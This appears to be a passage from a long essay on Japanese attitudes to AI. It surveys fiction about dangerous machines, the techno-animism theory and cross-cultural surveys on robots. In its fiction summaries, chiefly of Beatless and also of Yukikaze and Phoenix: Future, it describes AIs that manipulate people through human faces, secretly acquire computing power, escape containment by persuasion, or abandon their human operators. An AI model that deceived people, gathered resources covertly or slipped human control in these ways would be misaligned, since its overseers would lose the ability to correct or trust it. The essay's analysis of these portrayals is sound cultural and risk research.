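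In Keiko Takemiya's comic *Toward the Terra* (1977–80), humans have ruined the Earth and chosen to be ruled by computers so that they don't do it again. The computers control who is born, who raises the children and what people remember. At fourteen, everyone takes a test that erases most of their childhood memories. The system hunts down a minority with telepathic powers, who eventually fight their way back to Earth. The disaster is that people can't easily reverse their decision to hand over control, even though the computers do roughly what they were built to do.

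The television series *Psycho-Pass* (2012–13) takes place in a Japan where the Sibyl System scans people's minds, assigns them careers and calculates how likely they are to commit a crime. Police officers carry guns that fire only when the system approves. The system is a network of human brains, taken from people whose criminal tendencies the scanners cannot detect, though most citizens think it is an impartial computer. The series is therefore about trust in automated judgement more than about an independent AI.

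Human villains also cause the disaster in *AI Amok*, a thriller released in cinemas in January 2020. By 2030 a medical AI called Nozomi manages the health of much of the population. It starts sorting people by whether they deserve to live and prepares to kill those who do not. The police blame its inventor and hunt him with a surveillance AI, but a police official turns out to have tampered with Nozomi. The lesson is that a country should not depend for its survival on one system that someone can hijack.

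Tezuka himself wrote one of the bleakest stories about machines going to war. In *Phoenix: Future* (1967–68), the last humans live in five underground cities in the year 3404 and let computers make their political decisions because they believe computers don't make mistakes. When a young official flees from one city, its computer quarrels with the computer of another. Each is certain of its calculations and refuses to compromise, so they declare war. Nuclear explosions destroy all five cities, and one immortal man remains to watch life evolve again. Tezuka was still drawing *Astro Boy* when he began this story, so neither work alone is a full guide to his views on machines.

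In Chōhei Kambayashi's novel *Yukikaze* (1984), the machines officially fight for humanity, in a war on a distant planet against aliens who invaded Earth. Yukikaze is a reconnaissance aircraft with an advanced computer and orders to bring its data home even if every other pilot dies. Its pilot gradually comes to suspect that the war is between the aliens and the computers, and that neither side needs people much. Near the end, Yukikaze moves itself into a newer aircraft and no longer needs its pilot, though it doesn't hate him.

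### Beatless and the uses of a human face

Machines can also cause harm by looking human. Hoshi's short story "Bokko-chan" (1958) is about a beautiful robot barmaid who can do little except drink and repeat what customers tell her. Customers find her charming because they imagine a personality for her. One falls hopelessly in love and poisons her drink. The bar's owner has been collecting the alcohol she swallows and serving it again, so everyone in the bar dies, though the robot had no plan to hurt anyone.

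Satoshi Hase built a theory around this weakness in *Beatless*, a novel that ran in the magazine *Newtype* from 2011 to 2012. It is set in the early 22nd century, several decades after machine intelligence passed human intelligence. The owners of the world's 39 superhuman AIs keep them cut off from outside networks for fear of what they might do, but go on using them because no company or country wants to do without the AIs' inventions. Some of these inventions work but can't be understood by any human, and people call them "red boxes".

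Androids do much of the ordinary work. They have no minds of their own, and shared software controls their behaviour. Higgins, one of the superhuman AIs, maintains that software for a company called MemeFrame. Higgins has also designed five far more advanced androids, which escape from the company's laboratory at the start of the novel. Each then begins to pursue its own purpose.

One of them, Lacia, saves Arato Endo, a kind-hearted seventeen-year-old, from an attack by hijacked machines, but first she asks him to become her owner and take responsibility for whatever she does. He agrees within moments because he is in danger and she looks like a girl who wants to help. He keeps responding to her as if she had a soul, even though she tells him plainly that she doesn't.

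Hase calls this "analog hacking". An android exploits the human tendency to see a person in anything with a human shape, much as a computer hacker exploits a flaw in software. A smile, a sad expression or a hand on the arm can change what people buy, whom they believe and what they are willing to risk, even if they know that the android feels nothing. The technique has ordinary commercial uses in the novel, such as Lacia's work as a fashion model. But it also lets a superhuman AI influence society without breaking into any system, because people will give it access themselves.

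Arato's friend Ryo, whose family runs MemeFrame, thinks that Lacia is manipulating Arato and that his trust in her puts everyone in danger. Ryo's suspicion is reasonable, because Lacia is secretly acquiring computing power and becomes the fortieth superhuman AI. A militant group that smashes androids accepts help from another of the escaped machines, which uses the group for its own purposes. Arato knows about most of this by the end but trusts Lacia anyway. The novel largely vindicates him, and Higgins is the AI that shuts down.

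*Beatless* includes most of the common worries about superintelligence: containment that depends on human guards, technology that nobody can inspect, competition that stops anyone from pausing, a secret attempt to gain resources, and escape through persuasion. Hase also asks whether humans can have a relationship with something far more capable than themselves without pretending that it is human, and he takes seriously the possibility that they can. A reader could finish the novel either more frightened of AI or more willing to trust it.

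The book may have influenced some experts. Hase, a novelist who had written at length about superintelligence, later joined the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He sat in meetings with some of Japan's leading researchers, who are among the people best placed to start a debate about superintelligence there.

### Which stories resemble the warnings

Warnings about superintelligence usually involve a machine that is more capable than people, becomes dangerous without a human villain, and cannot be stopped by people alone. The table shows which of these three elements appear in each of the main works.

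| Work | Main danger | More capable than people? | No human villain needed? | Beyond human power to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Astro Boy*, "The Blue Knight" | Revolt | Only in strength | No | No |
| *Casshan* | Revolt | Mainly in strength | Yes | Partly |
| *Nobita and the Steel Troops* | Revolt and invasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* | Dependence, then revolt | Yes | Yes | Partly |
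| *Vivy* | Revolt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Koe no Ami* | Rule by computer, manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Toward the Terra* | Rule by computer | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| *Psycho-Pass* | Rule by computer | Partly | No | Partly |
| *AI Amok* | Rule by computer | Partly | No | No |
| *Phoenix: Future* | War between machines | People believe so | Yes | Yes |
| *Yukikaze* | War between machines | In combat | Yes | Unclear |
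| *Beatless* | Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Partly |

*Steel Troops*, *Vivy* and *Koe no Ami* pass all three tests, and *Phoenix: Future* nearly does. *Beatless* gives the most detail on how a superhuman AI might gain influence, though its ending is gentler. The Blue Knight and *AI Amok* depict plenty of destruction but would not prepare anyone for the argument that a well-intentioned laboratory could build something it cannot control.

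In many of these stories, a friendly machine helps to save people. Riruru rewrites the first robots, Vivy stops the massacre, Lacia keeps her promise to Arato, and Casshan has a robot dog. Even the darker works often suggest that the best protection against bad machines is a good one. This idea resembles Yamakawa's hope that symbiosis with AIs could avert catastrophe, and it could make a person feel calmer about the danger without denying it.

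### Friendly machines in the West

Western fiction has the same mixture. The article in Reactor calls Japanese comics and cartoons the best source of stories about good robots, but its final example is *Bumblebee*, a Hollywood film about a girl and her loyal robot. Commenters objected that the West had many other good robots, including Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and the robot hero of Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". One pointed out that Asimov had grown tired of menacing robots as early as 1940 and begun writing about machines that engineers build and maintain like any other.

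Even the Terminator, the usual symbol of Western fear, became a friend. In the 1984 film, he tries to kill the mother of humanity's future leader. In the 1991 sequel, a Terminator of the same model protects her ten-year-old son, learns from him and sacrifices himself. The first film earned about $78 million worldwide and the sequel more than $500 million. *Terminator 2* still has an AI that starts a nuclear war, so it features both friendly and dangerous machines, much like *Steel Troops*. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), with a lovable robot hero and an autopilot that keeps humans comfortable and helpless, seems similar to *Tin Labyrinth*.

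One of Reactor's readers suggested that Western robots want to become human or to replace humans, while Japanese robots are content to remain robots and serve. This fits Doraemon well, and it would explain why a robot companion might seem less threatening in Japan. But it fits Tezuka's Astro Boy poorly, because although Astro is obedient, many other robots in the series want freedom, and the Blue Knight is willing to kill for it.

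Americans grew up with R2-D2, Data and WALL-E and are still far more nervous about AI products than people in Japan, so friendly robots in fiction do not guarantee calm. The friendly-robot explanation therefore works only if Japanese fiction portrays robots as friendlier, on balance, than American fiction does. Testing that would require counting friendly and hostile portrayals in the most popular works from both countries.

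### Who saw the dark stories

A defender of the explanation can reply, with some justification, that *Doraemon* reached everyone while *Beatless* reached science-fiction fans. The *Astro Boy* comics have sold more than 100 million copies worldwide, and 40% of people in Japan with access to a television watched the 1960s series at its height. *Psycho-Pass* and the 2018 adaptation of *Beatless* aired late at night. The works that explore superhuman AI most carefully are probably among the least known.

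But the most popular franchises also have dark stories. *Doraemon* films about robots that enslave or overthrow people have drawn substantial audiences. *Steel Troops* took about $20 million at the box office and *Tin Labyrinth* took $26 million. A remake of *Steel Troops* in March 2011 took $32 million and brought the story to a second generation of children. For comparison, the 2023 *Doraemon* film, about an ideal city that robs people of their will, took $46 million. The Blue Knight also became a major character in the 2003 television version of *Astro Boy*.

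Box-office figures still understate how much more people have seen of Doraemon, a friendly robot who helps with homework, than of the robots in *Steel Troops* who want human slaves. Doraemon has been on television almost every week since 1979, while *Steel Troops* lasts 97 minutes. The friendly image should have much more influence if fiction works by repetition, but the hours matter less if one frightening story can stay with someone for life.

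*Beatless* had a small audience, so it probably didn't affect national opinion. It may still have reached AI researchers, who are more likely than most people to read science fiction. If those researchers have been quiet about AI catastrophe, a lack of Japanese fiction on the subject is unlikely to be the reason.

A list of a dozen works can disprove the claim that Japanese fiction has only friendly robots, but it cannot show which kind is typical, because anyone could pick twelve gloomy or twelve cheerful stories from the thousands that Japanese writers and studios have produced. Plots also don't show what audiences remember. Tezuka spent years explaining that *Astro Boy* was not a celebration of technology, but many of his readers still loved it as one. To find out whether the stories made people calm about AI, researchers would have to ask the audience, and compare people who grew up with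 stories about friendly robots with those who did not.

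## Techno-animism and its supposed religious roots

If people in Japan already felt that a machine can have a soul, they might not need Astro Boy to make them fond of machines. Techno-animism is the scholarly term for seeing a soul in machines and seeking a friendly relation with them. Writers who credit it with Japan's calm about AI usually describe it as an ancient inheritance from Shinto or Buddhism, but the theory of techno-animism dates only from the 1970s, and its early proponents disagreed about which religion was responsible.

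### Where the theory came from

The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"), traces the idea to a lecture that the ethnologist Tadao Umesao gave in 1973 to an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto. Umesao said that animism, which scholars had considered a primitive stage of religion, was still alive in Japan. He argued that the gods had begun to move into buildings, machines and tools because cities were displacing the plants and animals in which they had once lived. As evidence, he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw ornaments on cars and bicycles and offering rice cakes to the telephone and the television.

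The word "techno-animism" seems to come from a 1983 essay by the anthropologist Takuji Okuno. Umesao had talked about gods, but Okuno meant something closer to friendship, in which people treat machines as warmly as other living things. In a 2002 book, he wrote that people in East Asia used to talk with the animals and plants around them, and that young people now have the same friendly relations with cars, phones, computers and robots. Okuno attributed this to Buddhism and contrasted East Asia, not Japan alone, with Western Europe.

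The historian of science Mitsukuni Yoshida credited Shinto. In a 1985 English-language book published by the carmaker Mazda, he pointed to factory workers who named the robots they worked with, and argued that a tool comes alive when it works alongside a person. In the essay reprinted in Green Shinto's *Robot animism* (2019), Ito recalls hearing a Japanese professor make the Shinto argument at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s.

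The American anthropologist Anne Allison made the term famous with *Millennial Monsters* (2006), her book about Pokémon and other Japanese toys. People often credit her with inventing it, an error Kureha corrected in a 2022 talk. Allison wrote that an "animist unconscious" runs through Japanese popular culture, in which spirits, robots and animals share one world. But her main subject was capitalism and how companies sell enchanted goods to lonely people.

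Kitano, then at Waseda University in Tokyo, gave the fullest religious account the same year in *‘Rinri’* (Japanese for "ethics"). He argued that an old belief in the spirits of the sun, mountains and trees later expanded to include everyday tools. People take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for burning instead of throwing them away. Some take their car to a shrine at New Year to pray that it has no accidents. In December 2005 a robot company took its new humanoid, Kiyomori, to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the success of the robot industry.

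These customs are real, but people might follow them for many reasons. A driver who has a car blessed may believe that it has a spirit, or may only want to avoid a crash, like a Catholic driver who carries a St Christopher medal. The company's prayer for its industry sounds promotional.

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, also published an influential article in 2006, arguing that people in Japan enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto makes everything sacred, including robots. He was one of several scholars who traced attitudes to robots to the contrast between believing in one God and believing that gods are present throughout the world. But Gygi points out in *Robot Companions* that, a few pages later, Geraci reports that Japanese factories widely held ceremonies to consecrate their new robots in the early 1980s, and dropped them as the robots multiplied. Geraci wrote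 that once robots were no longer exotic, "'animism' disappeared from the workplace." If robots were sacred because everything is, they should have remained sacred after they became common.

Geraci also cited a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama, which he had read about in a magazine. Two later scholars borrowed the example as evidence of Shinto thinking, although the magazine had called the robot a Buddhist monk machine. An Australian journalist interviewed its designer and the curator of the chapel. They told him that the robot never forgot an anniversary, never made a mistake and gave its services free.

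### A soul is one thing, friendliness another

Kureha divides the theory into three claims. The first is an observation, that people in Japan see souls in artificial things and are friendly to them in a way Westerners are not. The second is an explanation, that this difference comes from traditional, mainly religious views of nature. The third is an evaluation, that the Japanese attitude is a better basis for a society where people live with robots. Someone could accept the observation and reject the other two.

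Even the observation is hard to test as it stands. Proponents rarely say whether "the Japanese" include foreign residents or people in Okinawa and Hokkaido, whose cultures developed separately. They also use "soul" variously to mean a mind, a life or something divine, and a person might grant a robot one of these but not the others.

The most important ambiguity in the theory is that it combines two attitudes, treating a machine as alive and being friendly toward it, when people can have the first without the second. A man who hits his television because the picture is bad treats it as if it were alive, but he is also violent toward it. Nomura and colleagues found in 2016 that children who abused a robot often thought of it as humanlike rather than as a mere machine. They abused it out of curiosity, for fun or because somebody told them to.

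Japanese folklore supports the same point. In stories at least as old as the Muromachi period (roughly the 14th to 16th centuries), tools acquire souls after many years and turn into gods or monsters called *tsukumogami*, some of which put curses on people. These stories are a problem for the theory because they show that people in Japan imagined souls in artificial things long before Umesao's gods moved to the city, and that a soul could make a household object more dangerous. Kureha suspects that the theory's proponents overlooked the stories because they were so attached to the idea that the Japanese had always lived in harmony with nature.

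### Do more people in Japan think objects have souls?

Some of this tendency is universal. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched simple geometric shapes move around described them as if they were living characters, and later studies showed that people treat computers as social partners without meaning to. But these reactions are automatic, and people don't actually believe the shapes are alive. The theory is right only if people in Japan differ from others in what they would say on reflection, and two surveys suggest that they do.

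Yamagata (1999) compared people in Japan with secondary-school and university students in Britain and Ireland, asking whether living and non-living things alike have life or a spirit. More of the Japanese respondents said yes. Takahashi (2020) asked students in Japan and the United States whether a soul can dwell in an object, and significantly more of the students in Japan said yes. Kureha, a critic of the theory, accepts both results as support for it.

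These surveys offer little support. Kureha reports which country scored higher but not by how much, so the gap may be small. Takahashi's survey appeared in a two-page conference report about how often vets in the two countries perform autopsies on pets. Both surveys relied heavily on students. Yamagata also asked whether humans, animals and plants are all fellow creatures, and more than 70% agreed, whatever their nationality or religion. As Kureha noted in the 2022 talk, the supposed contrast disappeared on this question.

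A newer and much larger study, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023), found almost the same average levels of animism in the United States and Japan on two sets of questions. The researchers asked 1,802 American and 1,979 Japanese adults how far they agreed with statements such as that a handmade object acquires part of its maker's soul, or that people sometimes feel attached to things as they do to other people. They also asked how far things such as the ocean have consciousness.

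There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. First, the researchers left out a group of questions about divinity in nature because they thought it too close to Shinto. That made the comparison fairer, but it also removed the questions on which Japan was most likely to score higher. Second, people in Japan may have been reluctant to agree with survey statements here, as they were in the Ipsos survey, so their belief could be somewhat stronger than the equal scores suggest. The same reluctance makes the two student surveys more impressive, since the Japanese respondents said yes more often despite it.

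Research on chatbots also suggests a cultural difference, though not one specific to Japan. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, ran two studies with 1,659 people in total. The first compared university students of East Asian and European backgrounds. The East Asian group expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative to talking to a person, and were less uncomfortable about somebody else bonding with one. The researchers attributed the gap to that group's stronger tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot. This fits Okuno's version of the theory, which was about East Asia, better than versions that depend on Shinto.

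Japanese people are probably a little more willing than Westerners to say that an object can have a soul. The evidence does not support the much larger difference described in popular accounts, which claim that people in Japan see everything as alive and Westerners see no objects that way.

### Are the people who see souls fonder of robots?

Ikari and colleagues also tested whether animism is linked to attitudes to robots, by measuring both in the same people. Respondents read 13 short descriptions of someone mistreating a robot, such as by repeatedly firing a pellet gun at it in the woods, and rated how acceptable each act was. People in Japan objected more than Americans did, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference.

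Within Japan, people one standard deviation above the average in animism scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in concern for robots. An earlier Japanese study by Okanda and colleagues had likewise linked animism to a belief that people can be friends with robots. Both findings fit the theory. In the United States, though, more animist respondents cared slightly less about robots, so the link between animism and concern for robots does not hold everywhere.

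Animism also fails to explain why people in Japan cared more about robots than Americans did, because the two countries were equally animist. The researchers' main explanation was anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are at the centre of the world and matter most. Americans scored higher on it, and those who believed it more strongly cared less about robots. This resembles Kaplan's argument that machines do not threaten people's sense of being special in Japan. On this view, Japan differs because people there have a more modest view of humans, rather than because they think more highly of machines.

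Religion mattered very little. Supernatural beliefs were linked to slightly more concern for robots in Japan and slightly less in the United States, but both links disappeared once the researchers controlled for animism and anthropocentrism. How often people went to shrines, temples or churches made no clear difference. Many psychologists still cite Shinto. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (2022) lists experience with robots, the media and a country's level of technology as possible influences on how people see machines, but suggests that history and religion may matter most.

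All of these results are about whether it is wrong to hurt a robot, which is a separate question from whether people like robots. Most people think it is wrong to shoot pellets at a bear, but they still would not want to be close to one. Kureha concluded from several international comparisons that the evidence was against the idea that people in Japan like robots more than people elsewhere do.

### The ancient roots

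The second of Kureha's three claims is that friendliness to machines grew out of an old friendliness to nature. This claim relies on a familiar contrast between Westerners who dominate nature and Japanese who live in harmony with it. Historians have sharply criticized this idea.

One of its common examples is the memorial services that Japanese communities held for the whales they had killed. According to the scholar of religion Ikuo Nakamura, people held these services out of awe and fear of the animals. He called it unrealistic to think that people in ancient or medieval Japan believed in the harmony of humans and nature, an idea from the late 20th century.

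Japan's forests have a similar history. The historian Conrad Totman found that logging had brought them to a crisis twice before the country industrialised, once in ancient times and again, more seriously, in the early modern period. They recovered because the shogun's government and the villages restricted felling and planted trees, for practical reasons. The historian Katsutaka Hōjō argues that bare hillsides were common until modern times. People forgot them after the war, when trees covered the hills as the government planted cedar and the rural population fell.

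Modern attitudes don't fit the contrast either. Oyamada and colleagues (2015) compared how people in four countries pictured nature and found that people in Japan, like Americans, tended to see it as scenery, while Koreans tended to see it as a partner to live with.

This history undermines techno-animism's claim that the Japanese were always kind to nature, and therefore the idea that they extended this kindness to machines. But deforestation is poor evidence about what people thought was alive, because a woodcutter can believe that a tree has a spirit and still cut it down. Nakamura's whalers seem to have taken the whales' spirits seriously, though they didn't expect them to be friendly.

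The ancient religion is partly a modern construction. Gygi, an anthropologist, notes that very little is known about early Shinto, and that the historian Toshio Kuroda called the idea of an original, independent Shinto a "ghost image". The gentle nature religion described in books about robots owes a lot to a group of popular Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, who wanted to connect national identity to a lost faith of the forests. Inken Prohl, who studied their writings, thinks it very unlikely that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that could usefully be called animistic. Edwina Palmer reads the oldest regional records as evidence of a rougher religion, in which people had to pacify violent gods before they could live beside them in peace.

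Present-day animism can be sincere and widespread without being old. But if people began explaining robots through Shinto only within living memory, the habit is a feature of modern Japan that itself needs explaining. Kureha accepts that people in Japan may be more inclined to see souls in artificial things, but says nobody knows how this came about or what effect it has had on robots. He regards the usual explanation, Japanese religion, as cultural essentialism, which treats a nation's culture as one fixed trait that explains what its people do.

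### What happens at a funeral for robot dogs

Journalists who write about robots with souls often mention the funerals for AIBO, the robot dog that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006. White and Katsuno, in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, describe one held at a rural Buddhist temple in spring 2018 and attended by about fifty people. The priest, Bungen Ōi, chanted for 109 robot dogs lined up on an altar, to release their spirits from their bodies. A small humanoid robot recited the closing scripture.

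The service had a practical purpose. Sony had stopped repairing the dogs, so a former employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, had set up a company called A-FUN to repair them, and it needed spare parts. Its staff call the broken dogs organ donors, and the ceremony helps owners part with them. Company employees outnumbered owners at these services, and afterwards they packed the dogs into boxes and took them to the service centre. The ceremony does have a real tradition behind it, as people in Japan have held memorial services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and also hold them for dolls.

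Ōi is difficult to classify as a believer or a sceptic. He told White that thinking was stupid and feeling was what mattered, though he had about a dozen books on subjects such as quantum theory and AI in front of him. He said AIBO had finally let him feel what his Buddhist teachers meant by saying that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature. Asked how a robot dog had done this, he answered in English, "Divine mercy". Matsunaga, a technology consultant, agreed that his possessions have spirits, "because I want to think so".

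White and Katsuno conclude that people at these events enjoy wondering whether a robot is alive and feel no need to settle the question. They are neither simply pretending nor committed to a doctrine. Many answers to surveys about whether objects have souls may reflect the same attitude, so it would be rash to infer from them how someone would judge a serious risk.

Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", by which he means that it describes what outsiders suppose the Japanese think. His own view is that people in Japan have many techniques for making a thing seem alive, which they use on particular things at particular times. For example, priests consecrate a statue of the Buddha by ceremonially opening its eyes, but nobody expects the statue to move afterwards. Even in one legend, in which a statue stepped down from its altar in 1082 and walked ahead of a priest, the priest was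 so astonished that he stopped walking.

Sony's AIBO robot dogs seemed most alive when they disobeyed. At an owners' meeting, one walked up to a paper screen and pushed its head through. An engineer would have blamed a sensor, but the owner attributed this to the dog's reckless personality. Other dogs ignored people whose voices they could not pick up, and so appeared to dislike them. Sony had planned for some of this. Its engineers rewrote Asimov's laws of robotics so that AIBO should love its owner but could sometimes say nasty things back.

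### Souls and superintelligence

The roboticist Nakajima comes closest to extending techno-animism to superintelligence, in a 2018 book that Kureha quotes. He wrote that people in Japan are not disturbed by the presence of superior beings around them, because they find gods in mountains, rivers and trees. People who believe in a single almighty God, by contrast, are said to find it hard to accept the creation of anything that surpasses humans. If he is right, a machine much cleverer than people might seem less outrageous in Japan. But that would not mean the machine was safe, since the gods in Palmer's records were also superior beings and people had to pacify them.

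Kitano's account gives a better reason for trust, but it depends on the robot having an owner, and a superintelligence might not have one. Kitano describes a tool's spirit as bound up with its owner, unlike the independent minds of robots in Western science fiction. People in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with the owner's name and the date of first use, when its spiritual life began. An owner who treats a robot properly can expect respect and good behaviour in return. Kitano suggests that this belief will make autonomous robots easy to accept. But autonomy weakens the bond that was supposed to keep the spirit friendly, and an AI that has escaped human control no longer has an owner in any useful sense.

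Some of the affection for robots in Japan depends on their having no inner life. Gygi went to a dance performance with a Japanese friend, Jun, who loved the small robots that kept falling over and getting up again. Jun found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and so no selfishness. A disabled visitor to an exhibition was moved to tears when an android looked at them steadily, because they knew it was not judging them. This reason for liking robots would not extend to a superintelligence with aims of its own, and even a robot dog that ignores commands is charming partly because it is small enough for its owner to pick up.

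Sacred things can also be frightening. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci argues that intelligent machines in fiction arouse both fear and attraction, much as God does in the theologian Rudolf Otto's account of religious experience. A person who sees something divine in AI might therefore fear it more than someone who sees only software.

Animism alone, then, predicts neither trust nor fear. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be "conscious and aligned by default", as the organisers of the 2023 alignment conference put it, must believe both that it would have a mind and that it would be well disposed to people. Techno-animism accounts for at most the first belief. Researchers could check for the second by asking the same people whether objects have souls and whether a superintelligence would treat humans well, but Yamagata, Takahashi and Ikari's team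 did not ask about superintelligence.

Ōi, at least, holds the first belief without being complacent. In a prayer he wrote for the robot dogs, he told the congregation that there is no difference between animate and inanimate objects. He also recalled that dynamite and radium seemed like blessings before they made people suffer, and warned that humanity will fall into crisis if it takes technology in the wrong direction.

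## Whether people in Japan like robots more than others do

Researchers have compared attitudes to robots in Japan and other countries for about twenty years, and few have found that people in Japan like robots more than others do. Several found Japanese participants less positive about robots than Americans, Britons or Austrians. Lee and Sabanovic (2014) noted that such research challenged the idea that people in Japan are uniquely accepting of robots. Most of the exceptions involve machines that look or act human.

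### How to measure an attitude to robots

Researchers usually measure attitudes toward robots with the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura of Ryukoku University and his colleagues developed in 2004. People rate their agreement with 14 statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Six statements are about dealing with robots in person, such as "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people". Five are about the influence of robots on society, including whether they would be bad for children. The last three are about emotions, such as whether being with a robot that has emotions would be comforting. Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements like that one, so a higher score always means a more negative attitude.

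The scale has two weaknesses for comparing countries. Syrdal and colleagues point out that Nomura's team wrote the statements from what people had said in open-ended surveys and grouped them using Japanese samples. Even a good translation may therefore miss what bothers people elsewhere. Most of the statements are also complaints. If people in Japan are generally reluctant to agree with survey statements, as the Ipsos results suggest, the scale will make them look friendlier to robots than they are.

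The implicit association test is a timed sorting task that tries to get round the problem of what people are willing to say. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, used a version with five rounds:

1. Silhouettes of robots and people appear on a screen one at a time. The participant presses one key for a robot and another for a person.
2. Words appear instead, and the participant uses the same two keys to sort them into pleasant and unpleasant.
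3. Silhouettes and words appear mixed together. One key now stands for both robots and pleasant words, and the other for both people and unpleasant words.
4. The keys for robots and people swap places, and the participant practises with silhouettes alone.
5. Silhouettes and words appear together again, but robots now share a key with unpleasant words and people share one with pleasant words.

Someone who associates robots with unpleasant things should be faster in the fifth round than in the third. Half of the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order. To get a score, researchers take the difference between a person's average times in the two mixed rounds and divide it by the standard deviation of that person's times. Scores run from −2 to 2. By convention, 0.15 is a slight preference, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one.

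MacDorman and colleagues warn that fast responses may reflect associations people have absorbed from their culture but don't share. In earlier research, heavy drinkers had negative associations with alcohol on the standard test and positive ones on a version that asked about their own likes. The test also compares robots with people, so it cannot distinguish someone who dislikes robots from someone who likes both but likes people more.

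### What people say in surveys

Sceptics most often cite a seven-country survey by Bartneck and colleagues, because Americans had the most positive attitudes in it. But the gap between Americans and Japanese was small. On the questions about dealing with robots in person, where 5 is the most negative score, Americans averaged 1.49 and Japanese respondents 1.75, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Japanese respondents were significantly less negative than the Germans (2.10) and the Chinese (2.17).

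The researchers concluded that people in Japan worry about the effect of robots on society, and particularly about emotional interactions with them. Their averages support only the concern about emotional interactions. On the social questions, respondents in four of the other six countries were more negative than those in Japan. On the emotional questions, Japan had the most negative average, at 2.84, but only its difference from Germany was statistically significant, and barely so.

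The sample makes even these rankings doubtful. About half of the respondents came from online AIBO forums, and they were much more positive than the rest. Forum members made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese but only 38% of the Germans, which raises the American and Japanese averages relative to the German one. The comparison between the United States and Japan is fairer, but it includes only 59 Americans.

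Bartneck's team also asked the forum members whether robots reminded them of humans, animals or machines. Those who said machines were more negative about robots' social influence and about emotions than those who said animals. People who see something alive in robots may therefore tend to like them more, but only 25 people chose animals, and the team did not test whether these perceptions explained the differences between countries.

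Syrdal and colleagues asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan to say in their own words, rather than on the scale, how they would feel about humanoid robots becoming widespread. In Britain 52% said nothing negative, compared with 29% in Japan. 38% of the Japanese answers mentioned harm to people's minds or social lives, such as laziness or unemployment, compared with 13% of the British ones. But people in Japan were also more likely to name a specific benefit (47% compared with 27%), so they may simply have had more to say, both good and bad.

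The British respondents were more relaxed about humanoid robots in general, but when the researchers asked what robots should not do, the answers were closer to the pattern Kaplan had predicted. Of the British respondents who named a forbidden task, 71% chose something that needs human qualities, such as caring for people or making decisions. In Japan 41% did, and the rest mostly ruled out things that would be wrong for anyone to do, such as crime and war.

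The same survey casts some doubt on the friendly-robot explanation. When asked where their impressions of humanoid robots came from, 68% of those who answered in Japan named only fiction, compared with 57% in Britain. If Japanese fiction makes people fond of robots, this group should have been fond of them, yet most of them volunteered something negative. But the British sample may have been unusually friendly to robots, because the researchers recruited it through people who had taken part in earlier robot experiments and passed the questionnaire on to acquaintances. In Japan, they surveyed students at lectures and company employees.

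A few years later, three of the same researchers, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, got the opposite result. Their online survey, reported in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, used a new questionnaire and found that the British felt more negatively about humanoid robots than the Japanese did, though young British people expected more of such robots. The survey also asked about family ties and religious commitment. *Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (De Boer, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the British were more negative regardless of either, which does not suggest that religion explains the gap. The reversal is a good reason not to rely much on any single survey of this kind.

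Other surveys are just as mixed. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) summarises several. Nomura and colleagues (2008) compared Japan, South Korea and the United States, and found people in Japan the most likely to assume that robots have autonomy and emotions, though someone could believe this without liking robots. Haring and colleagues (2014) found Japanese and European attitudes about equally positive, though people in Japan were more likely to say that a robot should look human. In another study that year, Haring's team had people in Japan and Australia meet a very humanlike android. The Australians rated it more likeable but less safe.

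A 2017 survey by the Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, covered Japan, Germany and the United States. Americans were the most interested in buying a home robot and had the most favourable view of robots that look like people, while people in Japan were the most comfortable with robots in daily life. For a diploma thesis in Vienna, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, Kanya (2024) showed a small service robot called Sota to people in Austria and Japan. The Japanese participants felt more uneasy about it.

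### What timed tests add

MacDorman and colleagues invited random samples of academics at Indiana University and Osaka University to take part in an online study, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese did. Since 95% of the Japanese participants were men, the best comparison is between the men. When asked directly, both groups preferred people to robots. On a scale from −3 (a strong preference for people) to 3 (a strong preference for robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.8 and the American men −2.2. The Japanese men also felt slightly warmer towards robots, averaging 0.9 against the American men's 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5.

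This difference disappeared on the timed test with pleasant and unpleasant words. The men in both countries moderately preferred people to robots, with an identical average score of 0.40. MacDorman and colleagues had suspected that people in Japan might describe themselves as fond of robots because they see their country that way. In earlier interviews, Japanese robotics researchers had often given Shinto animism as the reason Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally.

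A second timed test used silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects instead of words. Both groups associated robots with weapons more than they associated people with weapons, and the Americans did so more strongly (0.23 against 0.15 among men). So unstated attitudes do differ between the two countries, in the direction the friendly-robot explanation predicts. But the difference is small, and the researchers offer a more mundane reason for it, which is that American robotics funding has gone largely into defence and Japanese funding into social robots.

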